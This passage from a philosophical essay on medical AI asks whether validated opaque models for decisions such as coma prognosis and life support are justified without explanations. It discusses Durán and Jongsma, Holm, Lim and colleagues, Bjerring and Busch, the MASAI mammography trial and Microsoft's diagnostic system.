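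People therefore need evidence about the process as well as its past results. Durán and Jongsma call such evidence *reliability indicators* and take four of them from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification compares a program's answers with solutions already known to be correct, and validation compares them with data from the world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of some choice they made. For a coma network, they could see whether forecasts change when the cleaning step discards slightly more of the EEG.
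- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Developers keep methods that have worked and drop those that have failed.
- *Expert knowledge.* People who know the field judge the system and its results.

All four kinds of evidence come from outside the algorithm, so a doctor or the doctor's hospital can have them even if the doctor cannot trace how the algorithm reached any of its forecasts.

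Durán and Formanek devised the list for computer simulations, and critics asked for indicators designed for opaque medical systems. A programmer who simulates blood flow through a tube can check the program against equations with a known solution, but no such solution exists for predicting from an EEG who will wake. Durán and Jongsma concede that some indicators need adjusting and that others are missing. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they say that the list was always meant to be open and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. They welcome the commentator Grote's suggestion that a system's estimate of its own uncertainty could be an indicator when combined with others.

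Véliz and colleagues noticed that the original article says in one place that reliability does not require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Durán and Jongsma presumably do not think transparency is necessary, since their reply presents reliabilism as an alternative that does not involve examining the algorithm's inner workings.

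### Why accuracy alone is not reliability

A later version of the theory requires much more than a good score. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network had an AUC of 0.954, which means that it ranked a random criminal above a random non-criminal about 95% of the time, not that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly, as Durán takes it to mean. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the original photos.

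Durán thinks that nobody would be justified in believing that a man is a criminal because this network said so. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with anything researchers know about crime. He therefore sorts reliability indicators into three types:

| Type of indicator | What it covers | What it might mean for a coma model |
|---|---|---|
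| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, data handling, tolerance of new settings | Few false predictions of poor outcome at hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge and established theory built into the system | Neurologists helped to choose the inputs and to define "recovery" |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities | Independent teams repeated the tests and argued about the results |

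Durán illustrates the last type with BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, and the team behind the proposal largely accepted the concern. Further research then supported using the drug. This argument and testing strengthened the justification for the system's output without anyone having to look further into the algorithm.

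A defender of plain validation could explain the face case differently. Perhaps the network picked up a difference between the two sets of photos that had nothing to do with crime, and a test on photos from other sources would have exposed it. Durán himself doubts that the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more varied set. If so, Wu and Zhang validated their network badly. But better photos would not fix a label that doesn't mean what its users think it means, and the "good outcome" label in coma models has this problem.

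The theory has weak points when applied to life support. Durán calls an algorithm reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. That is a very low standard for predictions of poor outcome, given that about half of the healthcare providers in the survey mentioned earlier would accept no more than one error in a thousand. It is also unclear what counts as a "true" output when a model gives a man a 4% chance of waking, since he will either wake or not. The natural fix is to require calibration, so that about 4% of patients given that prediction recover, and to set the tolerable error rate separately for each use.

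Taken literally, Durán's definition also justifies a doctor in believing a reliable model's forecast even if she has no evidence that the model is reliable. Suppose two night doctors use the same well-tested coma model, but one has read the validation report and the other downloaded the software on a whim. Both would be justified because the same reliable algorithm produced their forecasts, yet a hospital would hardly agree that the careless doctor had good grounds. The 2021 version avoids this if we take the indicators as reasons that somebody must actually have. The doctor need not have them all herself, since a hospital committee could examine the evidence on her behalf, much as regulators do for the drugs she prescribes.

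Durán admits that he has no general answer to how to weigh the indicators or what to do when the indicators conflict. If a coma model had very few errors on record but neurologists distrusted it, a hospital could not decide from the theory whether to use the model.

### From a justified belief to a decision

Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that even a fully reliable output does not settle what to do. They describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. When it reports a raised risk, doctors who believe the forecast can still defend different choices. Some give antibiotics at once for safety. Others wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

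Véliz and colleagues agree that belief and action need separate justification, but they think opacity makes it harder to get from a justified belief to a justified action. An algorithm's recommendation of chemotherapy, for example, may depend on assumptions about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, or about whether the patient would want to be resuscitated. If neither doctor nor patient can find these assumptions, they can't replace them with the patient's own.

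Durán and Jongsma reply that this kind of problem comes from offering the patient a single option, and would arise with a transparent system too. They would have the system list several suitable treatments, with doctors or the system adding the risks and side effects of each. For coma, a forecast is safer in this respect than a recommendation. If a model outputs "4% chance of recovery, defined as living independently after six months", the family can decide whether that chance justifies continuing treatment, whereas the output "withdraw treatment" already contains that judgment. This answer works only as far as developers can separate facts from values. The definition of recovery shows that they can't do so completely, though they can at least print it next to the number.

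### What good validation looks like

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI comes close to what London asks for. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

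Nobody knows on the day of a scan which cancers the readers missed, so the researchers followed the women and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes after 19 exclusions.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
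| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found, so screening must have found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That fits the 29% increase in detection reported in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, which also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

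Finding more cancers does not necessarily help women, because some tumours would never have threatened their health. A better measure of harm is the rate of interval cancers, which screening missed but which were found later. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just within the 20% margin that Gommers and colleagues had set for calling AI no worse. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, but it did establish that screening with AI finds a larger share of cancers with no more false alarms and much less work.

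This result did not require anyone to understand the network. Both groups of women came from the same population and had the same follow-up, and the system was compared with the care they would otherwise have received. It is hard to see what explaining the network's weights would add to a hospital's decision about whether to adopt the system.

A trial of coma forecasts could copy the Swedish trial's random assignment, but not everything else about it. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every scan, so the results support using a radiologist and AI together and provide little evidence about AI alone. Missed cancers also came to light regardless of the AI's result. But when a patient dies after a mistaken forecast of death, nothing similar reveals the mistake.

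### When the machine is more accurate than the doctor

If a system is much more accurate than doctors, the Validation View seems to support using it and perhaps even deferring to it. Microsoft AI published the most striking evidence for this in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers come in. Several simulated roles discuss the possible diagnoses.

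According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors. On 325 more ordinary emergency cases, it scored 80.3%, compared with 46.8% for the doctors. The tests it ordered would have cost a third to a half as much as those the doctors ordered.

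The case for deference follows from arithmetic. In 1,000 cases like the emergency ones, the machine is right in 803 and the doctor in 468. The best case for the doctor is that she is right in all 197 cases the machine gets wrong. Her other 271 correct answers are then in cases the machine also gets right, which leaves 532 that only the machine gets right. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the machine at least 73% of the time. A doctor who knows only these averages, and nothing special about the patient, should defer to the machine when they disagree.

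An earlier version of the study had drawn heavy criticism. King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the group had only 21 doctors, who were denied textbooks and the help of colleagues. In the 2026 study the doctors could consult reference materials, and the gap was still very large.

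The doctors in the study still worked alone. The study did not include the specialists and medical teams who usually handle such cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The same article reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the hard cases without the simulated discussion, which added only about four points. So most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model, and little came from the part of the process that looks most like a team of doctors giving reasons.

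The simulation also left out much of what a doctor learns at the bedside, such as whether a patient hesitates, misremembers or looks worse than the notes suggest. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), another AI agent supplied the answers from existing records, and when a record lacked the information, it could generate an answer nobody had observed in the patient. The emergency cases all had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%), so the answers used to score such cases also need checking.

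Libnanews adds that the emergency set excluded patients admitted directly to intensive care, where someone resuscitated after cardiac arrest would normally go. The study measured whether diagnoses were correct but did not track how patients fared after treatment. The study is strong evidence that an opaque system can reason from a written record better than a generalist working alone. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, comparing the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions. Coma forecasts would need separate evidence, because diagnosing diseases well from a record does not show that a system can predict who will wake.

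### Reliable for patients like this one?

In practice, a doctor always knows something about her patient that the earlier calculation in favor of deferring to the model left out. He might be a 62-year-old man with failing kidneys, treated at this hospital this year, and the model's error rate may differ for each of these groups. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing the right group the *reference-class problem*.

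Suppose a model that predicts coma outcomes is tested on 1,000 patients who would recover with continued treatment, and it wrongly predicts a poor outcome for ten. Its error rate is 1%. But 100 of these patients had kidney failure, which slows the clearance of sedatives, and nine of the ten errors were among them. The error rate is therefore 9% for patients with kidney failure and about 0.1% for the other 900. If the family of a man with kidney failure heard only the 1% figure, they would greatly underestimate the error rate for patients like him, even though 1% is correct for the whole group.

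Narrowing the comparison group to people more like the patient can leave too few to estimate the model's error rate precisely. Suppose four of the 100 patients with kidney failure were also his age and had received the same sedative, and the model made no errors among them. The true error rate for such patients could still be as high as 53%. A broader group gives a more precise estimate, but the people in it may differ from him in important ways.

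Sparrow and Hatherley describe real systems for detecting skin cancer whose training images came almost entirely from fair-skinned people, so other patients might not benefit. More varied data do not always help, because a single model for diabetic patients of several ethnic groups may fit none of them well if the signs of disease differ between groups.

A system's reliability can also depend on place and time. Durán thinks a system may be only locally reliable, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched what local doctors thought best. That measures agreement, so it does not by itself show that the local doctors were right. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has learned to suspect serious cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the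 factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm may still overestimate how serious cancer is in people from the area, and some of them may have operations they do not need. This overtreatment is hard to recognise afterwards because the surgeon did remove a tumour. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it, and that Durán and Jongsma's indicators would miss it.

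In a coma unit, a change of sedatives could make a network less accurate, since it may have learned patterns that reflect the old drugs.

Defenders of validation can reply that drugs have the same problem. Trials show that a drug works on average, and doctors still have to judge whether it will work for an 85-year-old with three other illnesses. Defenders can also say that AI should be judged against the alternative for the same group of patients. In the mammography trial, AI-supported screening found 71.1% of cancers among women with extremely dense breasts, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). That is well below the overall figure of 80.5%, so a woman in this group should not take much comfort from the overall figure. But screening without AI found only 60% of cancers in such women, so she still has good reason to prefer the AI.

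Comparing a model's accuracy with a doctor's is less decisive when the choice is about life support. A mammogram has to be read, so the better reader should read it. But a doctor with an unreliable forecast of death can often wait before acting on any forecast. A model that makes errors in 9% of patients with kidney failure might be more accurate than the doctor and still be far too unreliable to justify stopping treatment.

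Opacity makes the problem harder to manage, because users may not know which groups to worry about. Neurologists know that sedatives suppress reflexes but do not change a brain scan, so they know to discount reflex tests in a heavily sedated patient. They have no such knowledge of a network that has found its own features in the EEG. Validation can supply some of it if developers report errors separately for each hospital, age group and sedative. Before anyone uses the system, London would also have developers search for the conditions under which its accuracy breaks down. Hospitals can then keep auditing it as their patients and practices change.

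Durán and Jongsma add that doctors need not be programmers, but they should at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. A doctor who knows that the validation study included hardly any patients with kidney failure has good reason to distrust a forecast for such a patient, even if she has no idea how the network reached it. A high uncertainty estimate from the model might also give her reason for doubt, but a model can make wrong forecasts with high confidence for kinds of patients that were rare in its training data, so developers would have to validate the estimate in the same groups as the forecast.

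## The case that clinicians need reasons

A doctor who has read a model's validation report may know that it does badly on patients with kidney failure, but she still does not know why it gave the man in front of her a 4% chance of waking. On the Explanation View, she is not justified in using that figure until someone offers her a reason for it, however good the testing was. Some philosophers who want doctors to have explanations do not make a claim this strong.

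### Fitting evidence to a patient

Holm defends the view from inside evidence-based medicine, the approach that ranks trial results above tradition and hunches. This is a surprising place to look for a defence, because evidence-based medicine has made doctors suspicious of treatments that rest on a good story, such as the radical mastectomies in London's argument. But Holm points out that using trial results is only part of it. A doctor also has to interpret the evidence, judge how it applies in the circumstances, and take account of what the patient wants. His argument comes down to four steps:

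1. In evidence-based medicine, a clinician has to fit the best available evidence to the individual patient.
2. To do so she must understand the evidence, and knowing that its source is usually right does not amount to understanding it.
3. A bare output from an opaque system gives her only a result and the system's track record.
4. So where she has to fit the evidence to a patient, validation alone does not justify her in using the output.

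Holm borrows an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts the removal of both breasts first, and lists the expected side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives, which is probably the first thing the patient will ask.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, and a calculation shows what a doctor can get wrong without understanding the forecast. A 4% chance of waking is the same as odds of 1 to 24. Suppose the doctor notices that the man moves away from pain, a sign four times as common among patients who recover as among those who do not. If the forecast reflects nothing about his movements, she should multiply the odds by four, giving 4 to 24, or a chance of about 14%. If the forecast already reflects them, she should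 leave it at 4%, because any adjustment would count the same sign twice. With a cut-off of 10%, the two answers lead to different predictions, and she cannot work out which is right from the model's accuracy, however high it is.

A defender of the Validation View can reply that the clinician needs better documentation, not an explanation of this particular output. If the developers publish a list of the model's inputs, she can see whether it received any information about the man's movements. The developers could also test whether patients who move away from pain do better than others with the same forecast. If they do, the model has missed something and doctors should adjust for it.

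These suggestions are good but incomplete. The list of inputs can mislead, because an EEG carries traces of facts that nobody entered. Sedatives alter brain waves, so a network's forecast may already reflect a patient's sedation even though its developers never gave it a drug chart. The statistical test avoids this problem, but only for signs that somebody thought to test and that enough patients had. A doctor often knows something about her patient that no study covers, such as an unusual drug he was taking at home. Then an account of what drove the forecast may be her only guide to whether to adjust it.

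Holm also argues that clinicians need to be able to justify the evidence they put before a patient, because they choose it and are responsible for its quality and relevance. But a doctor who prescribes lithium can justify her choice by pointing to the trials, and it is unclear why she could not justify an AI's forecast in a similar way.

Holm's conclusion is cautious, and he concedes that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system simply because it has passed its tests. He thinks more is required when doctors share a decision with the patient. Decisions about life support are also shared, with a surrogate in the patient's place, so his argument covers the coma case. But even if validation is not enough for these decisions, it doesn't follow that a post-hoc explanation must supply what is missing. A table of how similar patients fared after each operation might help the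 woman with breast cancer more than an account of how the system ranked the operations.

### Whether the doctor knows

*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) makes a different argument, about knowledge. In its example, a doctor uses an opaque system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is reliable, the doctor has evidence that it is, and its prediction may well be true. Schmidt and colleagues argue that he still does not know that it is true, because he is lucky to be right.

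Philosophers widely agree that a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time has a true belief, and may have had every reason to trust the clock, but does not know the time. One explanation is that the belief could so easily have been false, since the same glance ten minutes later would have misled her. The *safety condition* says that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. (The name has nothing to do with the safety of patients.)

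On the ordinary version of this condition, what matters is how things stand in the world, whether or not the person can tell. If a network is working well and was in no danger of failing, a doctor's belief in its output is safe, even if he could never have noticed a failure. Schmidt and colleagues use a version they call Safety\*, which they apply relative to the doctor's own perspective. Their argument then runs roughly like this:

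1. A doctor knows that a prediction is true only if, relative to his perspective, his belief in it could not easily be false.
2. AI systems can malfunction, including ones with a good record.
3. The doctor cannot check whether the system's output is correct, so he could not tell a malfunction from a sound prediction.
4. Too much depends on the prediction for him to ignore this possibility.
5. Relative to his perspective, then, his belief could easily be false, despite his evidence that the system is reliable.
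6. So he does not know that the prediction is true.

High stakes presumably matter because they require a careful person to rule out more possible errors, even though they don't make a malfunction any more likely. A nurse can direct a visitor to the lift from memory, but she reads the label twice before injecting potassium.

In the coma case, suppose a hospital runs an EEG network on 1,000 patients. It works properly for 990 of them and predicts a poor outcome for 30% of these, or 297 people. For the other ten, a fault in how the software reads their files makes it predict a poor outcome whatever their condition. The fault affects only 1% of patients but accounts for ten of the 307 predictions of poor outcome, or about 3%. A doctor looking at the screen cannot tell these ten predictions from the other 297, and if the fault arose after the validation study, the published error rate does not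 include it.

One objection is that requiring reasons would rule out far too much knowledge. Most doctors could not explain how a blood analyser works, yet they surely know a patient's potassium level after reading the result. The best reply is that hospitals can check the analyser by repeating the test, running a sample whose value they know, and looking for familiar kinds of failure. For instance, a high level of neuron-specific enolase can come from red blood cells that burst in the sample, and the laboratory can test for that.

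This reply saves the argument, but the argument now supports the doctor's need to check the output, and opacity is only one reason he might be unable to do so. He could run the coma network on another stretch of the same patient's EEG or on a stored recording with a known outcome, or he could order a brain scan. Such checks might rule out a malfunction without explaining how the network works. An explanation that looked equally convincing whether or not the network was working would not help him detect a malfunction.

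One can also ask whether doctors need knowledge at all. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million arguably does not know that it will lose, but she would be foolish to spend the prize money before the draw. She is justified in believing that the ticket will almost certainly lose, and that is enough to act on. Durán and Jongsma claim only that reliabilism gives doctors justified belief, so a doctor could have that and still lack knowledge in Schmidt and colleagues' sense.

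Justified belief seems to be enough for most medical decisions. Withdrawing life support is a harder case because it cannot be reversed. But if doctors had to know that a patient will never recover, and not just think it very likely, the conventional tests would not be good enough either. The Korean study of the European rule found no false predictions of poor outcome and still could not exclude an error rate of about 3%. Doctors held to that standard could never withdraw life support on the basis of a prognosis, and patients with no prospect of recovery would be kept on ventilators.

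The argument is stronger as a case against acting on a single prediction that nobody can check. The European rule already follows this principle by requiring two signs. Burst blood cells can distort the enolase level without affecting whether the pupils react to light.

### Learning from a model's reasoning

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, ask what doctors gain from seeing how a model works, setting aside arguments that patients are owed transparency. They claim that transparency counts in favour of a model, but that greater accuracy or speed could outweigh it. They do not try to show that the justified use of AI requires transparency.

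Lim and colleagues use "critical engagement" to mean what coworkers do in a good argument. One states a conclusion and the grounds for it, and the other considers whether the grounds support it and whether to change her mind. A model usually cannot respond to objections, but a doctor can examine its grounds as she would those in a letter of advice. Lim and colleagues expect this to improve her judgement and therefore her patients' care.

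In the main example, a doctor plans one treatment and a transparent model recommends another. She finds that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, looks into it, and learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked. She changes the plan, and she will know what to look for next time. In a variant, she discovers that the model has wrongly linked the disease with the patient's ethnicity, so she keeps her own plan.

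With an opaque model, she would have to either overrule a system that is right more often than she is or act against her own judgement without learning what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, think the second option would take away some of her integrity, because it would separate her actions from her convictions. That loss seems small compared with a patient's life, and junior doctors accept it every week when they defer to senior ones. Losing the chance to learn matters more, because she may repeat the mistake with the next patient.

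Transparency can also help when a clinician and a model agree. Lim and colleagues imagine a nurse with a gut feeling that a patient who has come to a clinic with breathing trouble is in cardiac arrest. A model gives the same diagnosis and identifies the breathing pattern as its basis, so the nurse learns what to watch for. The example is medically odd, since people lose consciousness within seconds when their heart stops. But an intensive-care nurse who senses that a comatose woman is about to wake could learn in the same way which signs prompted that feeling.

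The paper's best real example also concerns cardiac arrest. Some patients receive extracorporeal resuscitation, in which a machine outside the body does the work of the heart and lungs. An AI system for predicting these patients' outcomes revealed an association between the outcomes and creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys. This finding led to a new score that includes creatinine, for deciding who should receive the treatment. Lim and colleagues add that researchers still need to find out why creatinine matters.

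In this example, however, researchers learned from the model by studying it. They turned what they found into a score, which they could then give to doctors who had never seen the model. This is a good reason to let researchers examine models, but a weaker one for attaching an explanation to every forecast on the ward.

Explanations may also be useless to the person who receives them. Lim and colleagues discuss an example from Muralidharan and others in which a system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, largely because he likes playing badminton. Hal cannot tell whether badminton stands for something relevant or reflects a quirk of the training data. Lim and colleagues answer that developers should design clearer explanations and hospitals should train doctors to use them. They add that Hal's doctor might take badminton as a sign of an active life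 and ask him what he values. But then the doctor is guessing what the model picked up on, and Lim and colleagues warn elsewhere that doctors who fill in the gaps in a recommendation may deceive themselves and their patients.

Another objection is that doctors need good reasons for a recommendation, whether or not those reasons produced it, and that a second program could write them. Lim and colleagues compare such a program to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. Because he can make any conclusion sound right, his speeches are no evidence that a particular decision was right. Even if the program gave only sound arguments, nobody would have tested whether they lead to correct predictions, whereas a validated model's own reasoning has passed that test.

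This is Lim and colleagues' most original point, and it depends on the explanation being faithful to the model. The tests covered the whole calculation, so a summary such as "creatinine was high" has not itself been tested. They therefore count a model as transparent only if people can understand it directly or if a second model describes it very closely. They take no position on whether such close descriptions are possible for the opaque models that hospitals would most want to use.

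Doctors who can see a model's reasons will sometimes reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model that gives a yes-or-no forecast is right for 950 patients out of 1,000. A doctor who catches 30 of its 50 errors but also rejects 38 of its correct forecasts is right for only 942, fewer than the model alone. Her review might still be worthwhile in a coma unit if her mistakes only prolonged treatment and the errors she caught would have ended it too soon.

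Critical engagement also takes time. Lim and colleagues accept that the delay may outweigh the benefit in emergency medicine, where minutes can decide whether a patient lives. Doctors forecasting recovery from coma usually have several days, so an intensive-care unit is one of the better places for critical engagement.

### When a less accurate model helps more

An interpretable model is simple enough for people to read directly, so they don't have to ask whether a second program has described it faithfully. London objected that preferring such models sacrifices accuracy and therefore harms patients. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) includes a chapter called "The dark side of accuracy", based on a paper Hatherley wrote with Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard about the virtues of interpretable medical AI. Hatherley concludes that reducing the risks of these systems depends on how people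 relate to them as well as on how accurate they are.

This allows a reply to London. A forecast helps a patient only through what people do with it, so the more accurate of two models can produce worse results. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, doctors on their own make the right forecast for 700, an opaque model for 900, and a readable one for 870. The doctors distrust the opaque model and use it for only 500 patients, chosen roughly at random. They are then right for 450 patients with its help and 350 without it, or 800 in all. If they use the readable model for 900 patients, they are right for 783 with it and 70 without it, or 853 in all.

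There is some evidence that people behave like this. Holm cites research in which clinicians said they needed explanations to justify decisions they based on AI. Lim and colleagues cite three studies which found that people can quickly come to distrust an automated aid that fails in a way they cannot explain.

London could answer that the problem is the doctors in the example, who would be right for 900 patients if they used the opaque model for everyone, so the hospital should persuade them to use it. That may be the best policy where persuasion works, but otherwise the hospital has to choose equipment that suits the staff it has. The argument therefore gives the hospital a reason to buy the readable model, but it doesn't give an individual doctor a reason to distrust the opaque one, since her own reluctance to use it is part of what makes it less useful.

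The choice between readable and opaque models would be easier if readable ones were just as accurate. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, report that recent studies have found interpretable or causal models that match the best available performance, and that such models have exposed hidden flaws in opaque ones. They conclude that developers should look for designs that are both accurate and explainable instead of assuming that they must choose. Lim and colleagues cite SERP, a score for predicting risk in emergency patients, which they describe as intelligible and performing very well.

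How far this extends probably depends on the data. A readable model needs inputs that already mean something to a doctor, like age, blood pressure or the level of a protein. An EEG is a long series of voltages, so somebody has to decide which features to measure before a readable model can use it. An opaque network can find features that nobody has named, which may explain its advantage. Free text poses the same problem, and nobody has built a points score that could replace the language model behind Microsoft's diagnostic system. For coma, it is still unclear whether a readable model can do as well, because the simple EEG score from Chongqing and the more complex CatBoost model had similar AUCs but in different patients.

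Even a comparison on the same patients can miss an important difference. Suppose both kinds of model are tested on 100 patients who would recover, and that in the long run one model wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 1% of such patients and the other for 3%. If their errors are independent, there is a 22% chance that the worse model will make no more errors in the test than the better one. Researchers might then report that the two performed equally well, although one is three times as likely to miss a patient who could recover. Either kind of model could be the better one, so finding no difference is a poor reason to choose the readable model for decisions about life support unless the study was very large.

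### A tool or an authority

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that a doctor should not treat an AI system as she would a leading specialist and adopt its judgement in place of her own, even if its record is much better than hers. An *epistemic authority* is someone whose judgement others have good reason to defer to. Kerasidou and Kerasidou adopt the philosopher Popowicz's account, on which doctors have such authority because of the scientific method behind their practice.

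Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medicine uses data to build theories about what causes disease, whereas AI comes from a tradition that looks for statistical correlations without theory. In their view, a doctor who deferred to AI would be accepting a claim that medicine's own method had not established. They accept that doctors might one day be content to know what is true without knowing why, but they think this would be a major change for medicine. Until then, they want AI to remain one of the doctor's tools.

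The contrast between the two methods is too sharp. London's examples show that doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. Kerasidou and Kerasidou can fairly answer that a randomised trial of lithium goes beyond correlation and shows that the drug makes patients better, even if it does not show how. But if a coma network passed such a trial, its use would be justified by the same method as the drug's, even though the network contained no theory.

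The conclusion is also compatible with the Validation View. A thermometer has no authority in this sense, yet doctors believe what it shows without asking for reasons. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* accepts that an opaque system can be reliable to some extent if people test and oversee it properly, but holds that reliable outputs do not make it an authority. In practice, the distinction may matter mainly after the network and the doctor disagree. A doctor who regards the network as a tool will check for a problem such as a loose electrode, while one who regards it as an authority has no reason to look further.

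### Which reasons would be enough

All these arguments start from work that a doctor still has to do after seeing a forecast, but an explanation that helps with one part of that work may be useless for another. To combine a forecast with what she knows about a patient, she needs to know which facts the forecast already reflects, and a rough list of the most influential inputs is often enough. Holm accepts simplified explanations and compares them to the ideal gas law, which is not completely true of any real gas but still helps people understand how gases behave.

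If the doctor wants to learn from the model, a rough list could do harm because she might memorise an association that the model never used, so Lim and colleagues insist on a close description. A simple model provides one automatically, though London's warning about mistaking its associations for causes still applies. A second test may help the doctor catch a malfunction better than any explanation would.

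Whether a clinician needs a causal explanation depends on what she plans to do. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, a list of influential features may be enough to tell someone about a risk, but to justify an intervention, a doctor needs to explain the mechanism or what would have happened otherwise. They cite the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who hold that a causal claim requires both statistical evidence and a plausible mechanism.

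A doctor may first present a forecast of recovery from coma to the family as a risk, then use it to justify stopping treatment. Suppose a model whose reasoning is fully traceable gives a man a 4% chance of recovery because his EEG was suppressed for most of the night. The doctor knows exactly what drove the forecast, but she does not know whether the suppression came from brain damage or from midazolam, a sedative that his failing kidneys have not cleared. If the drug is responsible, she should wait and repeat the recording. A blood test for midazolam could help her decide, and she would have the same reason to order it if the model were opaque.

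## What patients and families are owed, and what the law requires

A doctor who suspects that midazolam is causing a bad EEG can order a blood test. The patient's daughter has to decide about life support, but she cannot order the test and depends on what the doctor tells her. A doctor might have excellent reasons for relying on an opaque system and still treat the family badly, because none of those reasons is an answer to the family's questions.

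### Sharing a decision

In *shared decision-making*, doctor and patient decide together, the doctor contributing medical knowledge and the patient contributing values and circumstances. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque systems conflict with this ideal. They assume for the sake of argument that a system is more accurate and better informed than any doctor. Other things being equal, the doctor should then follow its advice, much as a general practitioner accepts a specialist's reading of a scan, but a doctor who does so can no longer explain his own recommendation.

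Bjerring and Busch use the example of Mary, the woman with breast cancer whom Holm borrowed for his argument. In one version, a network uses hundreds of variables to put her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%, and she asks why her risk is so high. In the other, the network recommends removing both breasts, but Mary strongly prefers hormonal treatment, and her doctor cannot tell her why that option scored so badly. Bjerring and Busch think she cannot make an informed decision without knowing this.

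They do not claim that opaque systems ignore patients' values. In their example, the system only assists the doctor, so he and Mary can still look for a treatment that suits her better. They also admit the example is extreme, because nobody can even guess at the network's reasons.

Mary may be asking why the software ranked the treatments as it did, or why hormonal treatment is unlikely to work on a tumour like hers. Answering the second question would help her more, but even a fully readable model might not do that. It could show that her age lowered the score without showing why age matters. Answering the first question would still sometimes be useful. Suppose the network ranked hormonal treatment lower because Mary's records say she often stops taking her tablets. If she stopped only once, ten years ago, when she could not afford them, she could correct the mistake, provided somebody told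 her about it.

### Patients already rely on things they cannot follow

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. A common reply to arguments like Bjerring and Busch's is that informed consent has never required patients to know how a treatment works, only what its risks and benefits are, as when they consent to lithium.

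Bjerring and Busch anticipate the reply that doctors already rely on tests and drugs they don't fully understand. They argue that when a doctor doesn't understand a blood test, some expert does. Even if nobody understands how a drug works, the doctor still knows who took part in the trials, how they were run and how large the effect was, so he can answer some of the patient's questions. An opaque network might have relied on a mixture of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, which would mean nothing to the doctor or the patient.

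But this compares what doctors know about a drug's trials with what they don't know about a network's inner workings. A properly validated network has been through trials too, and Blackman and Veerapen point out that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in its data without any explanation of the output. The remaining difference is that a drug's success rate describes a group, whereas the network gives Mary her own figure. Her doctor can tell her how often such figures are right, but not what about her produced this one.

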